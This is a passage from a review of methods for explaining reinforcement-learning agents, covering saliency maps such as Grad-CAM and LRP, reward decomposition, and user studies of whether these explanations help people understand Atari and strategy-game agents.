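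Grad-CAM's own score had hardly changed. Covering patches with artificial black lowered the classifier's confidence so much that the order in which the researchers covered them barely mattered, which hid Grad-CAM's advantage. The ranking of the two best methods, Grad-CAM and one that combines attention with gradients, also depended on what covered the patches, though the differences between them were within the margin of error.

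The study also tested HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and feature maps cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first. This could in principle help with agents, for which an object's effect may depend on its position. On the scans, HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM (0.417 under attention blocking). That result may not hold for games, because the classifier was right only 57% of the time and a tumour's position doesn't change whether it is a tumour.

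Because a convolutional agent has no attention to block, the tester can instead make the object seem absent, as Dai and colleagues did with their average frame. Repeating the test with a second way of covering the pixels and including random maps as a baseline also helps. A good result then shows that the output depends on the marked pixels, but it doesn't show what the agent uses them for.

### Turn the reading into a prediction

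Researchers have often interpreted saliency maps without testing whether they reflect the policy. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. In every claim, the researchers took the bright areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three claims came with further evidence. One was supported by maps from additional runs of the game, and the other two by changes to the image, such as adding an object.

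Some of the claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could refute this. They recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. For the BeamRider agent that wasted its torpedoes, the claim would be that the torpedo display is salient, that the agent has learned to associate unspent torpedoes with firing, and that it fires early as a result.

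Atrey and colleagues tested three such claims in Toybox, which provides versions of several Atari games that let researchers change the game state directly. If they move an enemy, the game draws a normal screen with the enemy in its new place, which avoids the artificial images of the previous test. They trained actor-critic agents and made three kinds of saliency map, one from pixel gradients, one from blurring and one from masking whole objects.

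#### The tunnel in Breakout

Breakout agents are known for digging a tunnel through the wall of bricks. Atrey and colleagues tested whether a saliency map that highlights the tunnel shows that the agent aims for it. If it does, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks shift sideways. But the highlight weakened when they moved the bricks to the left and strengthened when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

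The experiment refutes the claim that the agent has a general concept of a tunnel. It doesn't show whether the agent aims at tunnels where it usually digs them, because the researchers measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

#### The score and the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, the player travels along a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as salient as the player. To test whether the agent used the score to guide its route, Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, showing random numbers, fixing it at one value, and making it count down from 3,000.

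The rewards changed in all four cases, usually because the agent died early, so the display influenced the agent, as the map had suggested. But the display's saliency over time was nearly the same as in the unaltered game, and the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was only 0.041 to 0.274. A reader could use the map to identify an influential object, but not to tell how it affected play or how much harm a particular change would do.

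The third claim was that enemies became more salient as they approached, because the agent had learned to avoid them. In 1,000 frames of normal play, one of the five enemies showed this tendency modestly, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were all between −0.063 and 0.039, so the pattern that had seemed obvious in the videos was not there. The experiment did not test whether the agent avoided enemies, so it doesn't show that the agent ignored nearby ones.

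Huber and colleagues object that this approach takes a lot of manual work and that a prediction may fail either because the map was wrong or because people misread it. This objection matters when comparing saliency methods. But either way, the experiment is useful for checking whether a particular explanation of an agent is true, as long as it measures what the agent does and not only what the map looks like.

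### Add up the saliency over objects, frames and agents

A single map also leaves a lot of room for choosing a convenient frame. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Beylier, Selder and colleagues (November 2025), replaces it with a number for each object, averaged over many frames and tracked throughout training. The main saliency method is relevance propagation (LRP), not Grad-CAM. For an object $o$, the number is

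$$h(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o} R^{(k)}_p(x)$$

Here $x$ runs over $N$ images, $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$ in the last hidden layer to the network's output, and $R^{(k)}_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to that unit. $S$ contains the most relevant units, which together account for at least 90% of the output's relevance. Suppose $S$ contains two units with relevances of 0.6 and 0.3, and the ball's pixels receive half of the first unit's relevance and a fifth of the second's. The ball's number for that image is then $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.36$.

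The researchers used the same 50 images throughout training, so any change in the numbers must come from the network's weights. An edge detector cannot explain such a change. The method requires labels showing which pixels belong to which object. For Atari games, they took the positions of moving objects from the game's memory.

#### The bricks in Breakout

Beylier and colleagues used four algorithms to train agents on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, with ten agents for each combination of algorithm and game. A2C and PPO are actor-critic methods, and QR-DQN is a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of possible returns. All four algorithms used the same convolutional layers.

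In Breakout, all the agents shifted relevance from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle before their rewards clearly improved. Later, the bricks' share of relevance rose to around 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 20% for A2C and PPO.

To test whether this mattered, the researchers recoloured the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. As a control, the researchers altered the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks, and no algorithm performed worse. DQN scored only about 200 points in the normal game, but QR-DQN scored about 400, as did A2C and PPO, so QR-DQN's reward did not reveal its weakness.

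The memory of past steps that DQN and QR-DQN learn from seems to be part of the cause. The bricks' share was much higher with a memory of 100,000 or a million steps than with 100 or 1,000. DQN agents with small memories also coped better with the new colours. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each memory size was tested with only three agents.

The algorithms also had distinct profiles in the other three games. The researchers measured how separate the groups of agents were on a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (full separation), and the values ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. They recoloured objects only in Breakout, so it is unclear whether the differences in the other games affect how the agents cope with change.

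#### Pong with two balls

In their own version of Pong, the researchers kept the rules of movement simple and varied the reward. One group of agents played with a single ball. A second group had an extra ball that brought no reward. A third group gained 1 point for hitting the extra ball and lost 1 point for missing it. The second group gave more relevance to the ordinary ball, while the third gave more to the extra ball.

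The researchers then gave 20 agents from each group 100 trials in which the paddle could reach only one of the two balls. The agents usually went for the ball with the higher relevance, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. Agents for which the extra ball was worthless still gave it some relevance and sometimes hit it, so the profile correctly showed a habit that earned no reward.

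This design is strong because the two groups with an extra ball see the same objects, but the objects are worth different amounts to each group. It tests agents in roughly the same way that the images with a shape and a digit tested classifiers.

#### Moving buttons

The third study used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The agent had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. It received images and proprioception (information about its own joints and muscles). The agents relied more on proprioception than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were, so they trained ten more agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm.

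These agents gave the buttons significantly more relevance than ten agents trained with fixed buttons ($p = 0.009$). But they had hardly learned the task, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the fixed-button agents, so the difference in relevance might partly reflect how far training had progressed, and not only whether the buttons moved. Repeating the comparison with pixel gradients gave an average difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically conclusive. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones, which should miss if they had memorised the positions.

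#### How far the numbers can be trusted

Beylier and colleagues repeated the Atari and Pong analyses with pixel gradients, smoothed pixel gradients and blurring. All three methods showed DQN and QR-DQN relying heavily on bricks, and they showed the same preferences between the two balls. The exact shares of saliency varied more. For example, smoothed gradients gave the bricks a larger share for A2C and PPO than the other methods did. In Pong, all three alternatives placed over 60% of their saliency on the background, far more than LRP did.

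The repetitions are also less independent than they seem. They measure effects on the last hidden layer and leave out the output layer, so randomising the output layer would not change their maps. They would fail the first test at the same layer where the original blurring method did badly. The LRP profile includes the output layer, but it doesn't compare one action with another, so it can't explain a particular choice.

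An object's size also affects its share of the saliency. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in Pong, its share was higher even before training. It is therefore riskier to claim that 60% of an agent's attention is on bricks than to claim that one agent relies on bricks more than another does on the same images.

### Hypotheses or measurements

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it without other evidence. Beylier and colleagues present their profiles as a measurement tool, but they likewise state that a profile alone can't establish whether the policy uses a feature, and they rely on behavioural tests for that.

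The results from Breakout and two-ball Pong support the stronger position, because the profiles predicted which agents would fail and which ball they would choose, across many agents and several saliency methods. Recolouring the bricks would have exposed the weakness without any maps, but the profile gave the researchers a reason to try the bricks first. This could save a lot of work in a task with too many objects to alter one by one. The evidence from the moving buttons is much weaker because it lacks a matching test of behaviour.

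Grad-CAM has less support as a measurement. It passed the randomisation test on classifiers and did well on the MRI scans, but Huber, Atrey, Beylier and their colleagues all used other methods on their agents. Adding up a Grad-CAM map over labelled objects would be easy for a wall of bricks but unreliable for a ball much smaller than one of the map's cells. Until someone runs comparable controls, a Grad-CAM map of an agent is a hypothesis about what affects its actions. The most direct test is to change the highlighted object in the game and count how often the agent acts differently.

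## What people learn from the explanations, alone and combined

An explanation that matches the policy is useful only if people can draw the right conclusions from it. Saliency maps and reward charts each leave out what the other shows. Computing a separate saliency map for each component Q-value connects the two.

### One map for each reward component

When Grad-CAM targets each component Q-value in turn and the components share their convolutional layers, the maps add up just as the Q-values do, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, the map for the total is therefore

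$$\sum_k w_k M^k = \sum_c \sum_k w_k^{c} M^k$$

where $w_k^{c}$ is the weight of feature map $M^k$ when the target is component $c$.

This sum can hide features that the separate maps show. Suppose a lander is above a rocky ledge beside the pad. The ledge adds 3 to the main engine's lead in the crash component, because thrust prevents an impact, and subtracts 3 from its lead in the distance component, because thrust carries the craft away from the pad. The two effects cancel, so the map for the total lead is blank at the ledge. The crash map highlights the ledge, and so does the distance map if the user reverses the sign.

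The combination has the requirements of both tools and produces many maps. Anderson and colleagues avoided gradients by altering objects in a strategy game and recording how each component Q-value changed. With six reward components, four possible targets and five kinds of alteration, their method can produce 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 maps for one decision. A reader could shorten the list by starting with the maps for the components in a minimal sufficient explanation.

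*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies Grad-CAM to component Q-values in the Atari game Gopher, where a farmer protects carrots. The agent earns 0.8 points for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In a frame where the farmer filled a hole, the map for the hole-filling component highlighted the scoreboard. The researchers call this a causal fallacy, because the score changes as a result of the reward. But the network may use the scoreboard, which would make the map accurate. Atrey and colleagues found that the score display influenced their Amidar agent. Erasing the scoreboard and checking whether the component Q-value changes would test whether the same is true in Gopher.

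Lu and colleagues also trained the network to predict each component of the immediate reward. A Grad-CAM map for this prediction highlighted the farmer and part of the ground, which is more sensible but still imprecise. The extra task lowered the agent's performance by 7.62%. The map also explains a prediction that the agent doesn't use to choose its actions.

### Learning the features behind each component

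Lu and colleagues then developed a causal extension of reward decomposition, in which the network learns a mask for each component during training. Each mask keeps some features of the network's internal representation of the screen and suppresses the rest. Like RD2, the method favours masks that keep few features and overlap little, and the features they keep must be sufficient to predict the reward.

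The method also trains the network to produce nearly the same features when something irrelevant changes. The designer decides what is irrelevant, and for Atari games the researchers chose the score display. A mask that leaves out the score display is partly a result of this choice, so it doesn't show that an ordinary agent would ignore the score.

The R-Mask version predicts the immediate rewards from the masked features, but its Q-values still depend on the whole screen. In the Q-Mask version, each component Q-value depends only on its own masked features. Both versions use the same next action for every component, so they avoid HRA's flaw.

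One example from Gopher shows how the masks complement the component Q-values. The agent chose to move left rather than move left and strike. The gopher component favoured this choice by 0.396 (0.882 compared with 0.486), and the hole-filling component opposed it by only 0.047. One R-Mask mask covered the gopher and the farmer, and the other covered the ground. Lu and colleagues infer that the agent was getting into position to earn both rewards at once. They acknowledge that some of these interpretations are subjective and leave a user study to future work.

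When the agent was given only the features kept by R-Mask, it chose the same action as before in 84.6% of cases in Gopher but only 65.8% in Ms. Pac-Man. So in about a third of the Ms. Pac-Man decisions, the masks left out something that affected the choice. Dropping the pressure for small, separate masks raised the figure to 88.2%, but those masks let almost everything through. The agent in Ms. Pac-Man can also eat ghosts only after an energy pill, so the masks for these two rewards often looked alike.

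Q-Mask doesn't have the first problem, because nothing outside its masks can affect the choice. But its masks were harder to interpret than R-Mask's in the Atari games, and its agent earned less reward in Ms. Pac-Man (19.75 compared with 27.86). The researchers could check the masks' accuracy only on a small grid with a monster and a treasure, where they knew the correct masks. Q-Mask was more accurate there, with an average error score of 0.51 compared with 1.91 for R-Mask. The researchers counted a score below 1 as good.

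### What the user studies measured

Most of the evidence on how people use these explanations comes from three user studies. Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars (bar charts of component Q-values), saliency maps, and the two combined. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested reward bars, and *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested saliency maps. None of the studies used Grad-CAM. Anderson and colleagues made their saliency maps by altering objects, and Huber, Weitz and colleagues made theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

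Someone may like an explanation and still fail to predict the agent's next action. They may also predict a sound agent well and fail to notice a faulty one. The studies measured different outcomes:

| Study | Describing the agent | Predicting its next action | Picking the better agent | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No results reported |
| Septon and colleagues | Yes, by its priorities | No | No | Yes |
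| Huber and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

None of them asked people to find a faulty agent.

### Describing the agent

Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. About 78% had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The researchers built a simple game in which the agent had to attack an object in one of four quadrants at each of 14 decision points. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points for harm to itself or its allies. After destroying an object, it moved to a new map with its remaining health.

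All participants saw the map, the agent's action and the score. One group saw nothing more, a second also saw saliency maps, a third saw reward bars and a fourth saw both. At the end, every participant described in writing how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored the answers on four basic concepts worth 25% each, then added a little for further insights and deducted a little for errors.

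The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither ($p = 0.005$). Across all four groups, people who saw reward bars scored higher than those who did not ($p = 0.012$), while the advantage for saliency maps was weaker ($p = 0.086$). Effect sizes calculated from the published test statistics show that having both explanations instead of neither accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores, while reward bars account for 5% and saliency maps for 2%.

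Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both saliency maps and reward bars to do significantly better than people with no explanation. They don't report a test comparing the combination with reward bars alone, so it is unclear whether the maps helped people who already had the bars.

The scoring may also have favoured the reward bars. One of the four basic concepts was that the agent maximises its score, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned this had seen the bars. The researchers had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so some participants may have been repeating what they had been told. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, as 10 of the 15 who noticed this had seen the maps.

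#### Reward bars with decisive moments

Septon and colleagues combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS, a program that summarises an agent's behaviour by selecting the moments when the agent's choice matters most. On a simulated highway, HIGHLIGHTS selected the moments with the largest gaps between the best and worst Q-values. In Ms. Pac-Man, where several actions are redundant, it used the gap between the best and second-best Q-values.

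In each study, two groups saw moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS and two saw randomly sampled moments. One group in each pair also saw reward bars. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent prioritized, or whether it prioritized both equally. After screening, the highway study had 127 participants and the Ms. Pac-Man study had 159.

The four highway agents had different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and driving in the right-hand lane. The three Ms. Pac-Man agents gave different weights to ordinary pills, power pills, blue ghosts and dying. Participants saw the reward-decomposition bars for every action in the highway task but only for the chosen action in Ms. Pac-Man, where they therefore could not compare it with an alternative.

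Reward bars improved the judgements in both studies. With randomly sampled moments, the improvement was significant on the highway ($p = 0.014$) and clearer in Ms. Pac-Man ($p < 0.001$). Septon and colleagues don't report standardised effect sizes, but a rough conversion from the p-values and sample sizes gives moderate effects, with a correlation of about 0.3 for the highway and somewhat more for Ms. Pac-Man. HIGHLIGHTS without bars helped only in Ms. Pac-Man ($p = 0.002$), and adding it to the bars didn't significantly improve judgements overall in either study.

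The combination seemed more useful when an agent's priorities were close. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. With bars and HIGHLIGHTS, 55% of participants ranked these correctly, compared with 44% with bars and random moments. Without bars, only 26% did so with HIGHLIGHTS and 18% with random moments. But in a similarly close Ms. Pac-Man case, no group was correct more than 31% of the time, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

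The groups with bars saw still images, while the others saw short videos, so the studies can't fully separate the effect of the bars from the effect of having time to examine a still image.

#### What HRA means for these results

Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, so the bar for power pills estimates the reward Ms. Pac-Man could collect from them if she pursued only power pills. She may collect a different amount under her actual policy.

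The bars are still relevant to her choices, because the agent picks the action with the highest sum. Participants also had to identify priorities, not forecast rewards. For the highway agents, the rewards set in training are a reasonable independent standard for the correct answers.

The Ms. Pac-Man results are harder to interpret. The rewards alone didn't determine those agents' priorities, so the researchers decided the correct answers by watching several full games and looking at the Q-values. Because the reward bars also showed Q-values, someone who read them accurately could agree with the researchers even where the values predicted the agent's behaviour poorly. The result shows that people can read reward bars, but it is weaker evidence that the bars helped them understand the agent's behaviour. Repeating the study with decomposed Q-learning and an answer key based only on behaviour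 would address both problems.

#### Saliency maps with decisive moments

Huber and colleagues used the same design with saliency maps instead of reward bars. They showed 133 people video summaries of three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One had learned from the normal score, another only from power pills, and the third from the normal score with a penalty of 100 for being caught by a ghost. Each summary contained five scenes, chosen either at random or by a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids similar scenes. Half the groups also saw a green overlay that marked areas of high relevance.

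Participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. The choice of scenes had a large effect. Participants without saliency maps averaged an object score of 2.5 with HIGHLIGHTS scenes and 1.5 with random scenes (effect size 0.34). Participants with maps averaged 2.55 and 0.73, respectively (effect size 0.58).

Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve object selection. With random scenes, people scored lower with maps (0.73) than without (1.5), though the researchers tested only for an improvement. When HIGHLIGHTS selected the scenes, people's written descriptions scored somewhat higher with maps (2.13) than without (1.50), but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.088$). Most of this gain came from people noticing that the agents relied on the area around Ms. Pac-Man.

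Fewer than a third of participants' explanations for their answers mentioned the green overlay. Some people found it hard to follow in a moving video. In a 2022 summary of the study, Huber and colleagues add that interpreting a map is harder for an agent than for an image classifier, because people also have to work out how the highlighted area affects the agent's long-term behaviour. One participant didn't know whether to prefer an AI that looked around the board or one that concentrated on a small area.

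### Predicting the next action

Of the three studies, only Anderson and colleagues' asked people to predict actions. At each decision point, participants predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and the explanation, so an explanation could help only with later decisions. This is a demanding but useful test. No group improved over time or was consistently the most accurate.

At four decision points, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted the agent's action correctly, so explanations could help little. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did no better than guessing. Everyone who had only reward bars got the first wrong. A few people with both explanations got it right, and their comments suggest that the saliency maps had alerted them to the agent's own health. In another case,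 the agent attacked an enemy fort instead of the tank that threatened its ally. Only 19 people predicted this, and 13 of them had seen reward bars.

At three decision points, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. Some people with both tried to account for everything they had seen, while those with neither relied on simple rules, such as choosing the enemy with the lowest health. At every decision point, having both explanations also added more time than the bars and the maps added separately, put together. People in this group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues suggest providing explanations on demand, so that people can ignore them when the choice is obvious.

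The evidence for saliency maps is no stronger in other research. Huber and colleagues cite two studies of image classifiers, one of them by the developers of Grad-CAM, in which maps helped people predict the classifier's output. People who saw the maps were still right only about 60% of the time. An earlier study of game-playing agents found no clear advantage from saliency maps.

### Satisfaction

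People's ratings did not reliably reflect how well they understood the agent. In Septon and colleagues' highway study, reward bars improved people's judgements but did not change their satisfaction or confidence. In Ms. Pac-Man, average ratings on a seven-point scale were between 5.34 and 5.39 with bars, HIGHLIGHTS or both, and 4.93 with neither. People who saw bars judged the agents' priorities better than people who saw only HIGHLIGHTS videos, but were not more satisfied.

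Huber and colleagues found that saliency maps did not significantly increase satisfaction either, but the choice of scenes did. When describing the agents, people without maps rated the videos an average of 3.63 out of 5 with HIGHLIGHTS scenes and 3.17 with random scenes.

### Finding a faulty agent

The best evidence that either tool helps people find faults came by accident. Anderson and colleagues' agent predicted large penalties for harming its allies even when it attacked enemies, because decomposed SARSA had included the agent's random attacks during training in its estimates. After training, the agent apparently never attacked an ally unless it had no other choice. Eight of the roughly 60 participants who saw reward bars noticed the exaggerated predictions, and no one without them did. Eight is a small share, but nobody had asked participants to look for a fault, and the agent's behaviour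 did not make it obvious.

Huber and colleagues came closer to a deliberate test by asking people which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf. When shown random scenes, people chose the higher-scoring agent 65% of the time with saliency maps and 54% without, a difference that fell just short of significance ($p = 0.062$). With HIGHLIGHTS, the maps made no significant difference. Participants with advanced AI experience did better with maps, but each group had only four or five of them. Scores also don't reliably identify faulty agents, since a high-scoring agent can have a serious weakness and a lower-scoring one may not be faulty.

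More recent user studies come closer to testing whether people can find an agent's faults, but they use explanations other than reward decomposition and saliency. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 people on whether explanations help them recognise why an agent failed. The explanations come from a world model, a learned simulation of how the environment responds to actions. The trial treats satisfaction, trust and mental effort as separate outcomes. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tests a query tool that people use, after about ten minutes of training, to explore an agent's behaviour on a simulated highway.

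A similar trial could test reward bars and Grad-CAM. Researchers could train some agents with a known fault, such as a missing penalty for being caught by a ghost, and mix them with correctly trained agents. They could then count how many faults people find with each explanation and how often people wrongly suspect a correctly trained agent.
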